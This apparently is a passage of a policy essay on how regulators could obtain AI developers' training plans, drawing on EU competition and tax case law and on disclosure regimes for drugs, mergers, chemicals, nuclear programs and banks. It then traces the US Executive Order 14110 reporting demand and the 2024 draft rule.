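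The General Court accepted this explanation, but in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016) the Court of Justice annulled the decision because its reasons were too short, vague and generic. The Commission had inspected cement companies more than two years earlier and had already sent several requests, so by March 2011 it knew enough to describe its suspicions properly. The Court reasoned that if the stated purpose is vague, judges can't assess whether the requested information is necessary, and the company can't tell how far its duty to cooperate goes.

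The standard becomes stricter as an investigation goes on. The Commission can be fairly general at the start, and it never has to reveal its evidence or set out a precise legal analysis. HeidelbergCement's victory had little practical effect because the Commission had already closed the cement investigation for lack of evidence in July 2015.

### Meta and the search terms

The Commission gave a much better explanation when it investigated Facebook's use of data. It sent the company, now called Meta, more than 100 questions in March 2019 and 83 more that August. In November 2019 it changed its method and ordered Meta to run set search terms through its internal documents and produce the results. After Meta objected, the Commission withdrew that order and in May 2020 adopted a narrower one with fewer terms. The new order covered the papers of three executives and threatened a penalty of €8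 million a day. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in a press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), that the case was the first in which the General Court had examined a search-term request under Regulation 1/2003.

In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the General Court first asked whether the Commission had clearly explained the purpose of its request. The Commission had listed its suspicions that Meta might have shared data with other companies on conditions that increased its own market power, used an app called Onavo to gather valuable data on competing services, and cut off rivals' access to Facebook data. It also referred to an announced plan to integrate WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, which might shut out competitors. Meta called the request a fishing expedition and a general audit of its business. The judges found the explanation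 clear enough because they treated the list as complete, so the Commission could not later claim to be investigating every use of data.

Meta then argued that the search terms would bring in many irrelevant documents. Some of the terms were everyday phrases, such as "big question", "for free" and "not good for us". But the Commission had taken them from Meta's own documents, some of which a UK parliamentary committee had published in 2018. "Big question" came from an email about a strategic decision to deny certain operators access to Facebook's programming interfaces, and the Commission expected the phrase to recur in replies and in emails about similar decisions.

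The General Court accepted this reasoning. Necessity requires only that the Commission "could reasonably suppose", when it makes the request, that the information may help it determine whether a breach took place. A search inevitably finds some irrelevant documents, and finding many of them does not make a term unlawful. Other terms combined fragments such as "compet" and "strateg", which would match many documents about competitive strategy. Meta argued that those terms produced too many results, and it lost on them too.

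Meta also lost because it gave only a few bad terms as examples of a general problem, saying that going through all of them would be unreasonable. The judges refused to assess the request as a whole, since one vague term does not make the others vague. They presumed that every term Meta had not specifically challenged was valid, and they ignored terms it first raised in its second round of written argument. This rule is hard on companies, because the Commission can write a long list and the company must challenge each item within the two months that EU law allows for bringing a case.

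The General Court did not allow Meta's lawyers to remove irrelevant documents before responding to the Commission. It thought that a company choosing what was relevant could leave out documents the Commission would want, and no one could check. The lawyers could still review the documents before handing them over, withhold those covered by legal privilege, and ask the Commission to return irrelevant ones.

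In October 2020 the General Court's president suspended the order for documents that had nothing to do with Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data, until the Commission set up a procedure for them. Under that procedure, Meta sends these documents on a separate electronic medium and may black out names. They go into a virtual data room, which a few members of the investigating team can open only while an equal number of Meta's lawyers are present. The lawyers can comment before the team puts anything on the case file, and a senior Commission official resolves disputes. The General Court found this procedure sufficient and rejected Meta's attempt to extend the data room to documents that mixed business and private matters, such as a performance self-assessment.

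None of this would help a company withhold a roadmap, because the data room protects people's private lives and a roadmap is entirely about business. The company would have to give the roadmap to investigators in the ordinary way. To protect its confidentiality, the company would have to rely on the Commission's duty of professional secrecy and on the rule that other parties with access to the case file cannot see the company's business secrets.

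Meta appealed, arguing among other grounds that the Commission had offered none of the filters that companies get during inspections, according to the grounds published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. At the hearing in November 2025, Meta accused investigators of "draining an ocean to catch a fish", as Crofts (2025) reported in *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands*, and the court's president cast doubt on how Meta was litigating its challenge. The Commission's lawyer said the request involved hundreds of search terms, not the thousands Meta alleged, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Meta slams EU's aberrant antitrust demands for data on Facebook* (2025).

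On February 26, 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice, proposed that it dismiss the appeal. A court press release, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026), summarizes his reasons. He thought that the number of documents requested cannot alone determine whether a request is necessary, and that the Commission does not have to show the relevance of each document when it makes the request. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were beginning their deliberations when he delivered it, and the 2023 judgment stands unless they set it aside. CNA's *Setback for Meta as court adviser backs EU regulators in data spat* notes that judges follow most such opinions. It also lists documents that Meta said the searches had caught, including autopsy reports on relatives and children's school reports. The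 Commission had already fined Meta €797.7 million in 2024 over its Marketplace service.

On June 3, 2026, in a case about the media group Vivendi, the General Court confirmed that the Commission may require messages from personal devices that staff use for work, as the law firm Van Bael & Bellis reports in *VBB on Competition Law* (2026). The investigation concerned a merger, but another law firm, McGuireWoods, considers the ruling relevant to ordinary competition cases as well. If executives discuss a training run on their own phones, the Commission may therefore be able to demand those messages.

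### Foreseeable relevance in the tax cases

Under a 2011 EU directive, a tax authority in one member state can ask its counterpart in another to collect information for it, provided the information is "foreseeably relevant" to a tax matter. According to the preamble, the phrase is meant to allow as much exchange as possible while stopping authorities from going on "fishing expeditions" or asking for information unlikely to bear on a given taxpayer's affairs.

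In *Berlioz* (2017), France wanted to know whether a French company had been right to pay dividends to its Luxembourg parent, Berlioz, without withholding tax. Luxembourg's tax office ordered Berlioz to answer, and it answered most questions. It refused to give the names and addresses of its shareholders and the size of their stakes, which it considered irrelevant, and the office fined it €250,000. The Court of Justice held that Berlioz could challenge the order when it challenged the fine. But the judge could check only whether the information "manifestly" had no foreseeable relevance, so a company wins only in clear cases.

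*État luxembourgeois v B* (2020) dealt with a demand for documents that officials could not identify in advance. Spain was investigating a taxpayer and wanted contracts, invoices and payment records from a Luxembourg company. The Court of Justice accepted the request because it identified the taxpayer, the company holding the records, the period and the type of document. The Court also held that the company must be able to challenge such an order without first disobeying it and waiting for a fine.

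A year later, in another Luxembourg case, the Court of Justice accepted a request about taxpayers whom officials could not yet name. The requesting authority had to describe a limited group by its common features and explain why it reasonably suspected that the members were breaking a specific duty.

These criteria would be easy to apply to AI. An official could name a developer, a six-month period and "records of training runs above 10^26 operations" without knowing any file titles. An official who did not know which companies to name could describe them by their computing power, but would also need to identify a specific legal duty that they might be breaking.

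### The European and American tests compared

The European Commission has to justify more at the start than an American agency does. It must name a suspected breach, and if the company asks, the General Court can check that the Commission had real grounds for suspicion, as the court did in *Cementos Portland Valderrivas v Commission* (2014). Under *Morton Salt*, an American agency needs no suspicion. After that, the burden moves to the company in both systems. Meta had to discredit the Commission's search terms one at a time, and an American company has to prove that compliance would disrupt its business.

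In the United States, a company can usually refuse a demand for information and wait for the agency to go to court. In the EU, a company can sue immediately, but it must comply while the case runs unless a judge suspends the order. The Commission can fine it for not complying without going to court first. In 2020, a judge suspended an entire order against Meta for about three months, then kept the suspension only for sensitive personal papers unrelated to its business.

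Neither system protects forecasts and strategy papers as a class. American judges ordered gas companies to produce their reserve estimates, and the General Court let the Commission search for Meta's strategy documents. Plans are harder to get in Europe because the Commission must suspect a breach. A past price agreement is an infringement, so any record of it is plainly relevant. A developer breaks no competition rule by deciding on its own to train a large model, so the Commission could not use Article 18 to ask for its compute plan out of concern about what the model might do. If the Commission suspected developers of agreeing on launch dates, it could ask for the same plan, because EU law forbids anticompetitive agreements even before anyone carries them out.

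The Meta case gives weaker support than it appears to for requests based on a company's plans. The General Court accepted Meta's announced plan to merge its messaging services as part of the suspicion, but the plan was public, the suspicion also covered several past practices, and the judges did not consider whether a plan alone would have been enough.

Lawmakers can remove the difficulty by giving a regulator a purpose other than punishing breaches, as the EU did in Article 91 of the AI Act, which covers requests to providers of general-purpose AI models. In a recent example from outside EU law, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, told Meta, TikTok and X in February 2026 to supply detailed figures on the posts they removed or restricted and on how many users saw harmful content. It had not yet opened a formal investigation of Meta under the same online safety law. X said compliance would cost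 it millions of pounds. The High Court in London later rejected the companies' argument that the demands were disproportionate (The Indian Express, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*).

With such a purpose in the law, the European procedure works better than the American one for obtaining plans, which quickly go out of date. HeidelbergCement waited five years for its judgment. A developer that fought a European order for that long would normally have had to hand over its list of planned runs in the first few months, while most of those runs were still ahead.

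## Industries whose regulators already see plans

In several industries, lawmakers have given officials a reason to see plans even when no breach is suspected. Drug companies, merging firms, chemical plants, governments with nuclear programs and large banks all send an authority documents about their plans. These range from two or three pages on next year's drug trials to a bank's projections of its finances in a hypothetical recession.

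### Drug trials

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in several countries, Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over tests on people. A company generally may not ship an unapproved drug to the doctors running a trial until it has an investigational new drug application in effect. The current federal regulations, in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, require a company to apply if it "intends to conduct" a trial, so the duty starts before anyone has taken a dose.

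Under rules the FDA issued in 1987, each application includes a general investigational plan, a brief description of the company's testing program for the following year. The plan gives the reason for the research, the diseases the company will study, the kinds of trials, the estimated number of patients and any especially serious risks that earlier tests suggest.

Many commenters on the draft rules opposed requiring a plan, for reasons an AI developer might give today. One argued that FDA did not need a company's development plan to judge whether a particular study was safe or scientifically sound, and that the rule might push companies to settle their plans too early. FDA replied in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that reviewers needed an overview of the coming trials to judge whether the technical data would support those trials and to advise the company.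 It expected the plan to run no more than three pages. It limited the plan to one year because it thought it unreasonable to ask a company on the first day about the fourth and fifth years of its research. A company that has not settled its plans only has to tell FDA so.

The company can depart from the plan during the year and usually doesn't have to report the change at the time. FDA is stricter about protocols, the detailed instructions for each trial. A company must file an amendment before it makes a change that significantly affects patients' safety, such as raising the dose, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. Each year the company sends FDA a progress report with a new plan. FDA proposed a different yearly report in *Investigational New Drug Application Annual Reporting* (2022), but the old requirement was still in the rules in June 2026.

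FDA reviewers have 30 days to read an application to start a clinical trial, and the trial can go ahead if they do not object. They can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops a trial, if patients would face an unreasonable risk or if the application lacks the information needed to assess the risk. Their other comments to the company are only advice. The FDA won't confirm that an application exists unless that is already public, and its disclosure rules exempt trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

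Congress separately limited what FDA's inspectors can see. Under section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, they cannot inspect financial data, pricing data, most sales and personnel data, or research data. For new drugs, however, they can see research data that companies must report or open to inspection under the trial rules. An inspector can therefore check the records of a trial that FDA knows about, but cannot freely read a company's research. A similar AI law might let inspectors check the compute logs of a training run that the developer had declared, but not the records of its other experiments. That would protect research well, though inspectors would struggle to find undeclared runs.

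### Mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of mergers and purchases above a certain size, and generally to wait 30 days before completing them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amended Complaint* (2025) recounts that Congress wanted the agencies to be able to sue before the companies had combined their assets and management, which can be difficult to separate again. An AI regulator could make a similar argument for early notice, since nobody can take back a model once it has been stolen or published.

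Item 4(c) of the filing form requires companies to submit, with the notice, studies, surveys, analyses and reports that staff or advisers prepared for an officer or director to evaluate the deal, if they discuss competition, market shares or the potential for growth. These papers can be as frank as any strategy document, but the FTC's *Item 4(c) Tip Sheet* (2016) shows that the category is quite narrow. It excludes ordinary strategic plans, even those that analyze competitors at length, because companies didn't write them to evaluate the deal.

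The agency makes three exceptions. An ordinary plan must be filed if staff attach it to a memo about the deal. Board minutes must be filed if they contain the same kind of analysis. The buyer must include a seller's routine market overview if one of the buyer's officers downloads it from the files the seller has shared. So if one frontier developer bought another, its regular roadmap would normally stay private, but a copy that executives attached to a memo about competition after the purchase would go to the government.

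Companies report about 2,000 deals a year, and most hear nothing more. In fiscal year 2025 the agencies issued 41 "second requests", which are much broader demands for documents, for about 2.1% of the deals, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*. The law exempts filings from public-records requests and bars officials from publishing them outside legal proceedings. The agencies are considering asking companies for waivers that would allow deal information to be shared with the Department of War.

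In October 2024 the FTC adopted a much longer form with about twenty new categories of information. One of them, "Plans and Reports", covered some of the ordinary strategy papers that item 4(c) leaves out. Filers had to provide the previous year's regular reports to the chief executive, and any reports to the board, if they analyzed competition in a product that both companies sold or were developing.

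Business groups sued, and on February 12, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the whole rule in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). By statute, the FTC can require only information that is "necessary and appropriate" for deciding whether a deal may violate antitrust law. The judge read this to mean that the benefits of a requirement must reasonably outweigh its costs. The FTC had estimated that the average filing would take 105 hours, up from 37. The judge found that the agency had not substantiated its claim that the longer form would help it detect illegal mergers and save staff time, and had not adequately explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives.

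The old form is back in use. An appeals court refused in March to suspend the ruling and later paused the FTC's appeal until December 31, 2026, according to *HSR Form Dispute* (2026) by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The FTC and the Justice Department say in their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) that the old form gives them too little information, and they may write a new rule whatever happens to the appeal.

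The agencies also complain in that request that they cannot extend the waiting period if companies change a deal while officials are still examining it. Another worry is deals that remove a competitor without a formal merger, for instance by licensing its technology and hiring its staff. Companies may also keep a deal just below the size at which they must report it. On November 3, 2026, the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences agreed to pay $10 million, and the seller of a smaller rival $2 million, to settle allegations that they had done this. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reports that Edwards paid $115 million for the rival when the threshold was $119.5 million, and also committed $25 million to the seller. The government alleged that the two payments were parts of one deal. The companies deny breaking the law. A compute threshold would similarly tempt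 developers to split one large training project into several smaller runs, so the law would need a rule for adding them up.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and covers factories that make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Companies report to their own government, which sends a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

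The treaty lists the chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 2 contains substances that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. A site must report if it made, processed or consumed more than a set quantity of one of these chemicals in any of the past three years, or expects to do so in the next one. The threshold ranges from one kilogram to one metric ton, depending on the chemical. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, governments declare the coming year's activities at least 60 days before the year starts, including how much each site expects to handle and when. If a company later plans additional activity, its government must declare it at least five days before it begins.

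This is close to how a reporting duty with a compute threshold would work, because expecting to cross the threshold is enough to trigger the duty. The treaty also allows less detailed reporting for Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts. Governments can declare production of these chemicals in ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 metric tons. A developer could likewise report that a planned run will use between 1 and 3 × 10^26 operations, which would tell a competitor less than an exact figure.

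The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses the declarations to choose which sites to inspect, and its inspectors then compare each declaration with the plant's records. Each government indicates how confidential its information is. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on protecting confidential information and a commission to settle disputes over leaks.

### Nuclear programs

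After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program alongside the facilities it had declared. At the time, governments could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant to send its design to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully. In response to the discovery, the IAEA's board asked governments in 1992 to send preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a plant or authorize one, and to update it as the design develops.

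In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, and agreements based on it are now in force in more than 140 countries. Under Article 2.a.(x), a government gives the agency its general ten-year plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, and for related research. The government sends these plans within 180 days after its protocol takes effect and updates them by May 15 each year.

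The ten-year period is far longer than in any of the other regimes, but the duty applies only to plans that "the appropriate authorities" in the country have approved. Officials do not have to report ideas they are still discussing, and a government can delay reporting a plan by postponing formal approval. The IAEA must strictly protect commercial and industrial secrets, and a country can shield sensitive equipment and information when inspectors visit.

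Iran's dispute with the IAEA over an enrichment plant shows why the law must define when a plan becomes a decision. Iran accepted the 1992 rule on early design information in 2003, then announced in 2007 that it was returning to the older rule. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about an enrichment plant it was building near the city of Qom, days before American, British and French leaders revealed the site. Iran argued that it had given more than the 180 days' notice the older rule required. The IAEA replied that Iran could not drop the newer rule on its own, so it should have reported the plant when it decided to build it. An AI law that required notice of a "decision" to train a model would cause the same argument unless it specified a record that marks the decision, such as the approval of the training configuration or the reservation of chips.

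### Large banks

Banks show their regulators more than companies in the other industries do. Federal examiners have inspected national banks since the 1860s, but banks began submitting most of their formal plans after the 2008 financial crisis.

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses. Under a Federal Reserve rule first adopted in 2011, banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets submit an annual capital plan covering at least nine quarters. The plan projects revenue, losses and capital in expected conditions and in a severe recession. It lists planned dividends and share buybacks and discusses any expected change in business strategy that would materially affect the bank's capital. The bank's board must approve the plan. If the bank's risks, finances or structure change materially, it has 30 days to submit a new one. The Federal Reserve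 uses these plans and its own stress tests to supervise how much capital the bank holds, and it can restrict dividends.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks to file resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without seriously harming the rest of the financial system. Each plan has a public section, which outlines the bank's businesses and its strategy for failure, and a confidential section with the details. Outsiders can therefore criticize the general approach without seeing figures that rivals could use. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found the plans of five large banks not credible. Wells Fargo's revised plan fell short again that December, and the regulators barred it from setting up new foreign banking entities or buying nonbank subsidiaries until it fixed the problems, which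 took until April 2017.

The largest banks also have resident examiners, officials who supervise one bank all year and often work in its offices. They read internal reports, question managers and can get documents without a subpoena. Embedded evaluators at AI companies work in a similar way, but the companies admit them voluntarily.

Even a large team of examiners can miss what a bank leaves out of its reports. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives traded from London, although dozens of officials were supervising it. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had omitted the portfolio from regular reports to its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and that the regulator had failed to investigate repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

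Bank examination reports and related correspondence are "confidential supervisory information". They belong to the regulator, and even the bank can't publish them without permission. Officials who leak trade secrets can face criminal charges. Congress has also let banks keep their legal privilege over documents they give to regulators, so their lawyers have less reason to object. But this secrecy also means outsiders can rarely judge whether supervision is working. The Federal Reserve published many of its records on Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank collapsed in March 2023.

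### What the regimes share

Each regime is based on a statute or treaty that names who receives the plans. It applies to a defined class of companies or governments and a defined list of information. The law protects that information from publication, and the officials who read it have a use for it, such as stopping a dangerous trial or choosing a site to inspect. These features remove most of the objections that courts raise against fishing expeditions, because a company can tell what it must send and why.

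The regimes also accept that plans change. Apart from merger review, each has a routine way to update them.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | How far ahead the plan looks | What happens if the plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Intention to test an unapproved drug on people | One year | The company sends a new plan every year and amends trial protocols before major changes |
| Mergers | A deal above a set size | The deal and the executives' forecasts about it | Officials cannot extend the wait if the terms change during a second request |
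| Chemical plants | Past or expected activity above a listed quantity | One calendar year | The government declares extra activity at least five days before it begins |
| Nuclear programs | A government's approval of a plan, or its decision to build a plant | Ten years for general plans | The government updates plans yearly and designs as they develop |
| Bank capital plans | $100 billion in assets | At least nine quarters | The bank submits a new plan within 30 days of a material change |

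Companies or governments prepare most of these plans specially for the authority. That protects internal files, but officials then depend on the filer's own description. In merger review, however, the agencies receive papers that executives used when deciding on the deal. Bank regulators get both kinds of document, so examiners can compare the formal plan with internal reports.

A standing list also changes when the legal argument takes place. The FTC fought over its merger form once, against groups representing thousands of companies. If it had demanded the same papers from each company individually, each could have raised its own objections. A single case settles the question for everyone, but if the agency loses, it can lose the information from every company at once.

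### How well the comparison fits AI

Drug companies and banks need official permission for what they do, so regulators can make disclosure a condition of that permission. AI developers usually need no licence to train a model, so a law requiring them to disclose plans would have to rely on fines or court orders. The merger system shows that this can work, since merging companies in most industries need no general licence but still file a notice and wait. However, the antitrust agencies can then sue under a law that bans mergers likely to reduce competition substantially. If no law defines which training runs are too dangerous, an official who reads about one can prepare tests or warn other agencies but may have no ground for stopping it.

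AI also lacks an agreed measure of danger. Chemical inspectors can weigh a listed substance, and the IAEA measures uranium and plutonium in kilograms. Training compute, the usual substitute, is becoming a worse predictor of a model's abilities. An FDA reviewer has animal test results before the first human trial, while an AI regulator reading a training plan would have tests of earlier models and the developer's forecast for the next one.

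Supporters of disclosure can reply that some of these regimes began before officials had good measures. The 1962 drug law required "adequate and well-controlled" trials, but FDA did not define that standard in detail until 1970. Examiners had been visiting national banks for more than a century before American regulators set explicit minimum ratios of capital to assets in 1981. Risk-based ratios came after an international agreement in 1988. Companies began filing merger notices in 1978, four years before the Justice Department adopted its present index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares.

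The reply is persuasive for banks, where examiners spent decades learning to recognize a weak bank, and partly persuasive for drugs, because doctors could already recognize many kinds of poisoning. It is weaker for mergers, since the Justice Department already had guidelines based on market shares. It fails for the chemical treaty, whose members agreed on the lists and quantities before they opened their factories to inspection. This history supports requiring developers to report plans while the measures are still poor. It gives less support to letting officials block a training run based on those reports, because the FDA and the antitrust agencies at least had a legal standard to apply from the beginning.

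The plans also differ in how much they reveal. A drug company's general plan covers one drug, and rivals may already know from patents or published research that the company is working on it. A frontier developer's roadmap could cover most of its business. Because there are very few frontier developers, officials also could not easily publish combined figures without revealing something about each company.

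The FTC lost the merger form case even though Congress had expressly let it decide which documents to require, because it could not show that the extra papers were worth their cost. An AI agency with a similarly worded statute would find that even harder to show, since it could point to few past harms that an earlier look at a developer's plans would have prevented. The ruling came from one trial court and may change on appeal. In the meantime, an agency could reduce the risk of losing in court by asking for something as short as FDA's three pages. Congress could reduce it further by writing the list of required documents into the statute, because courts do not review whether Congress weighed costs against benefits, as they do with agencies.

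## The first United States demand for training plans, 2021 to 2025

The first American demand for AI training plans came from President Biden. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supply, because Congress had passed nothing more suitable. The demand led to one confidential survey in January 2024 and a draft rule that September, and it ended in January 2025. By contrast, lawmakers or treaty negotiators designed the reporting systems for drugs, mergers, chemicals and banks.

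### From public data to private reports

The early proposals would not have required companies to disclose anything confidential. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments develop their own staff and tools for measuring AI. Officials would test products already on sale, follow results on public benchmarks, and read research papers to estimate how much computing power each advance had taken. A footnote ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information.

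Whittlestone and Clark thought this would give enough warning because the technologies then affecting society had spent more than a decade in research. They also pointed to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, and so roughly indicate what unbuilt systems will do.

Their plan depended on developers continuing to publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the compute and design details, citing competition and safety. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, therefore suggested asking the companies directly. Under their voluntary pilot, developers would send the British government a "training run report" with the expected compute, the type and location of the chips, and the results of safety tests, ideally at least a month before training began. A policy manager and two technical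 experts would read the reports.

Mulani and Whittlestone saw two main risks. The reports could leak to competitors or criminals, and developers might avoid tests that could reveal dangers if officials would see the results. To reduce the second risk, they suggested telling developers in advance how officials could use the information, and perhaps protecting developers from liability.

Others wanted the reports to be compulsory. In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, recommended requiring developers to report training runs above a threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed mandatory reporting alongside voluntary disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection.

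Some developers said they wanted the government to know more about their work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer he wanted the government to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing." In June 2023 Anthropic (2023) asked the Commerce Department to "require pre-registration" of large runs. Anthropic's summary, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, describes a confidential national registry in which developers would list the model's specifications, the computing infrastructure, the intended completion date and their safety plans before training started. This proposal was close to a duty to report training plans, which the government ordered several months later.

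### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

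Companies had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis":

- current or planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it, and how they protected that file;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things.

Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

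The order did not explain how a company "demonstrates" an intent. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definitions, the duty applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. A company that had a plan but no model could have argued that the duty did not yet apply. The draft rule later addressed this by making a planned training run the trigger.

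### Section 705 and its limits

The order cited the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, but did not name a section. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo by the legal research institute LawAI, identified section 705 as the main one, and Commerce later relied on that section.

Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to survey industries that matter to the military.

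Congress added some protection against speculative requests. Before officials use the power, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and establish that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish its answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who deliberately leaks them, or anyone who deliberately refuses to report, faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter the executive responsible for the report.

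### The January 2024 survey

The bureau sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. The survey was an information demand because it went to selected companies and asked about their situation at a single point in time. Commerce announced on social media that reporting had begun, with an emphasis on safety test results, but LawAI later found no public details of the requirements. Major developers and cloud providers had submitted their first answers by September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

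For a short time, the US government held confidential answers from leading developers. The law protects those answers, so outsiders cannot tell how specific the companies were about future training runs or whether officials used the answers.

### The September 2024 draft rule

The bureau then proposed to replace the one-time survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. The Federal Register (2024) published the text on September 11, two days after its release. The rule would have applied to organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, American citizens and permanent residents, and any individual located in the United States.

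Two activities would have triggered a report. One was a training run using more than 10^26 operations. The bureau specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, because a company that counted the pair as one would get about half the total. The other was acquiring or building a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier calculation has that peak, so this test would have covered companies able to complete a reportable run in roughly a month, whether or not they had decided to start one.

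Companies would have reported in stages. Each quarter, by April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15, a company would email the bureau to identify any covered activity under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If its answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to correct them. If they were complete but unclear, it would have seven days to answer follow-up questions and could ask for more time. Once a company had reported a covered activity, it would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

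Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025. A developer decides on March 10 to start a training run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations on August 4 and expects it to take 90 days. The bureau had no deadline for sending its questions, so the dates for them are assumptions.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 10, 2025 | The company approves the run. It owes no report yet. |
| April 15 | Its first notice covers plans up to October 15, so it includes the August run. |
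| April 25 | The bureau sends its questions. |
| May 25 | The company's answers are due. |
| June 4 to June 11 | The bureau asks for clarification, and the company has seven days to reply. |
| July 15 | The second notice covers plans up to January 15, 2026, and includes the run again. |
| August 4 | Training starts. |
| October 15 | The third notice reports that the run is under way. |
| November 2 | Training ends. |
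| January 15, 2026 | The fourth notice covers the quarter in which the run finished. |
| April 15, 2026 to October 15, 2027 | If the company has no more large runs or clusters to report, it confirms this seven times. |

The government would have learned of the run 111 days before it started and had full answers almost eight weeks before. That would have been enough time to prepare tests or warn the agencies that protect against cyberattacks. In general, a company that planned a run at least six months ahead would have given three to six months' notice, depending on when the run started relative to the reporting dates.

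A company that decided quickly might have started training before it had to report the run. It could have approved a run on April 20, started it on July 10 and reported it on July 15. The draft could have closed this gap with little extra burden by requiring a separate notice before training began. The draft also left open whether a company had to add up several runs on the same model. It counted later fine-tuning as training, but the threshold applied to a "training run", so a developer might have argued that pre-training and a long stage of reinforcement learning were two runs, each below 10^26.

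### Frequency, cost and security

When it published the draft, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The compute threshold was higher than the amount used to train all or virtually all models then in use. The rule was written for the next generation of models, which is why its six-month look-ahead mattered so much.

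The bureau expected the reporting to take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. Among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly the time three filings on the FTC's longer merger form would have taken. Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that the burden is small because a company planning such an expensive run already knows when, where and how it will train. That is convincing for the first notice but less so for the detailed questions, because the bureau's list of topics was open-ended and a company could not know in advance how much work the questions would involve.

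The department asked for comments until October 11 on three points, the first being whether companies should file notices quarterly. A quarterly schedule gives companies predictable filing dates and lets them report honest changes of plan in the next notice without appearing to have broken a promise. It also produces reports that mostly repeat the previous one. Requiring a single notice 60 days before each training run, with an update if the plan changed materially, would have meant fewer filings and no surprise starts, but officials would have had less advance warning.

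The second point was how to collect and store information that the bureau called extremely sensitive. With so few companies, one set of files would show what most leading American developers intended to train over the next six months, which foreign spies and competitors would have wanted to know. *Frontier AI Regulation* had recommended collecting only what was clearly necessary, setting rules for how long officials keep it, and limiting access to a small number of staff. The draft partly met the first recommendation by keeping the first notice brief, but it set no date for deleting the answers and had companies send their notices by email.

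Belfield adds that release dates and cost structures can be commercially sensitive, and proposes sharing them only with governments when publication would do too much harm. He also suggests that officials check whether the expected training time, compute, amount of data and ability in a report roughly fit together under the scaling laws, and ask more questions if they don't. This check works best for pre-training.

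The third point was the thresholds themselves, which the order told Commerce to update as the technology changed.

### Was the Act the right law?

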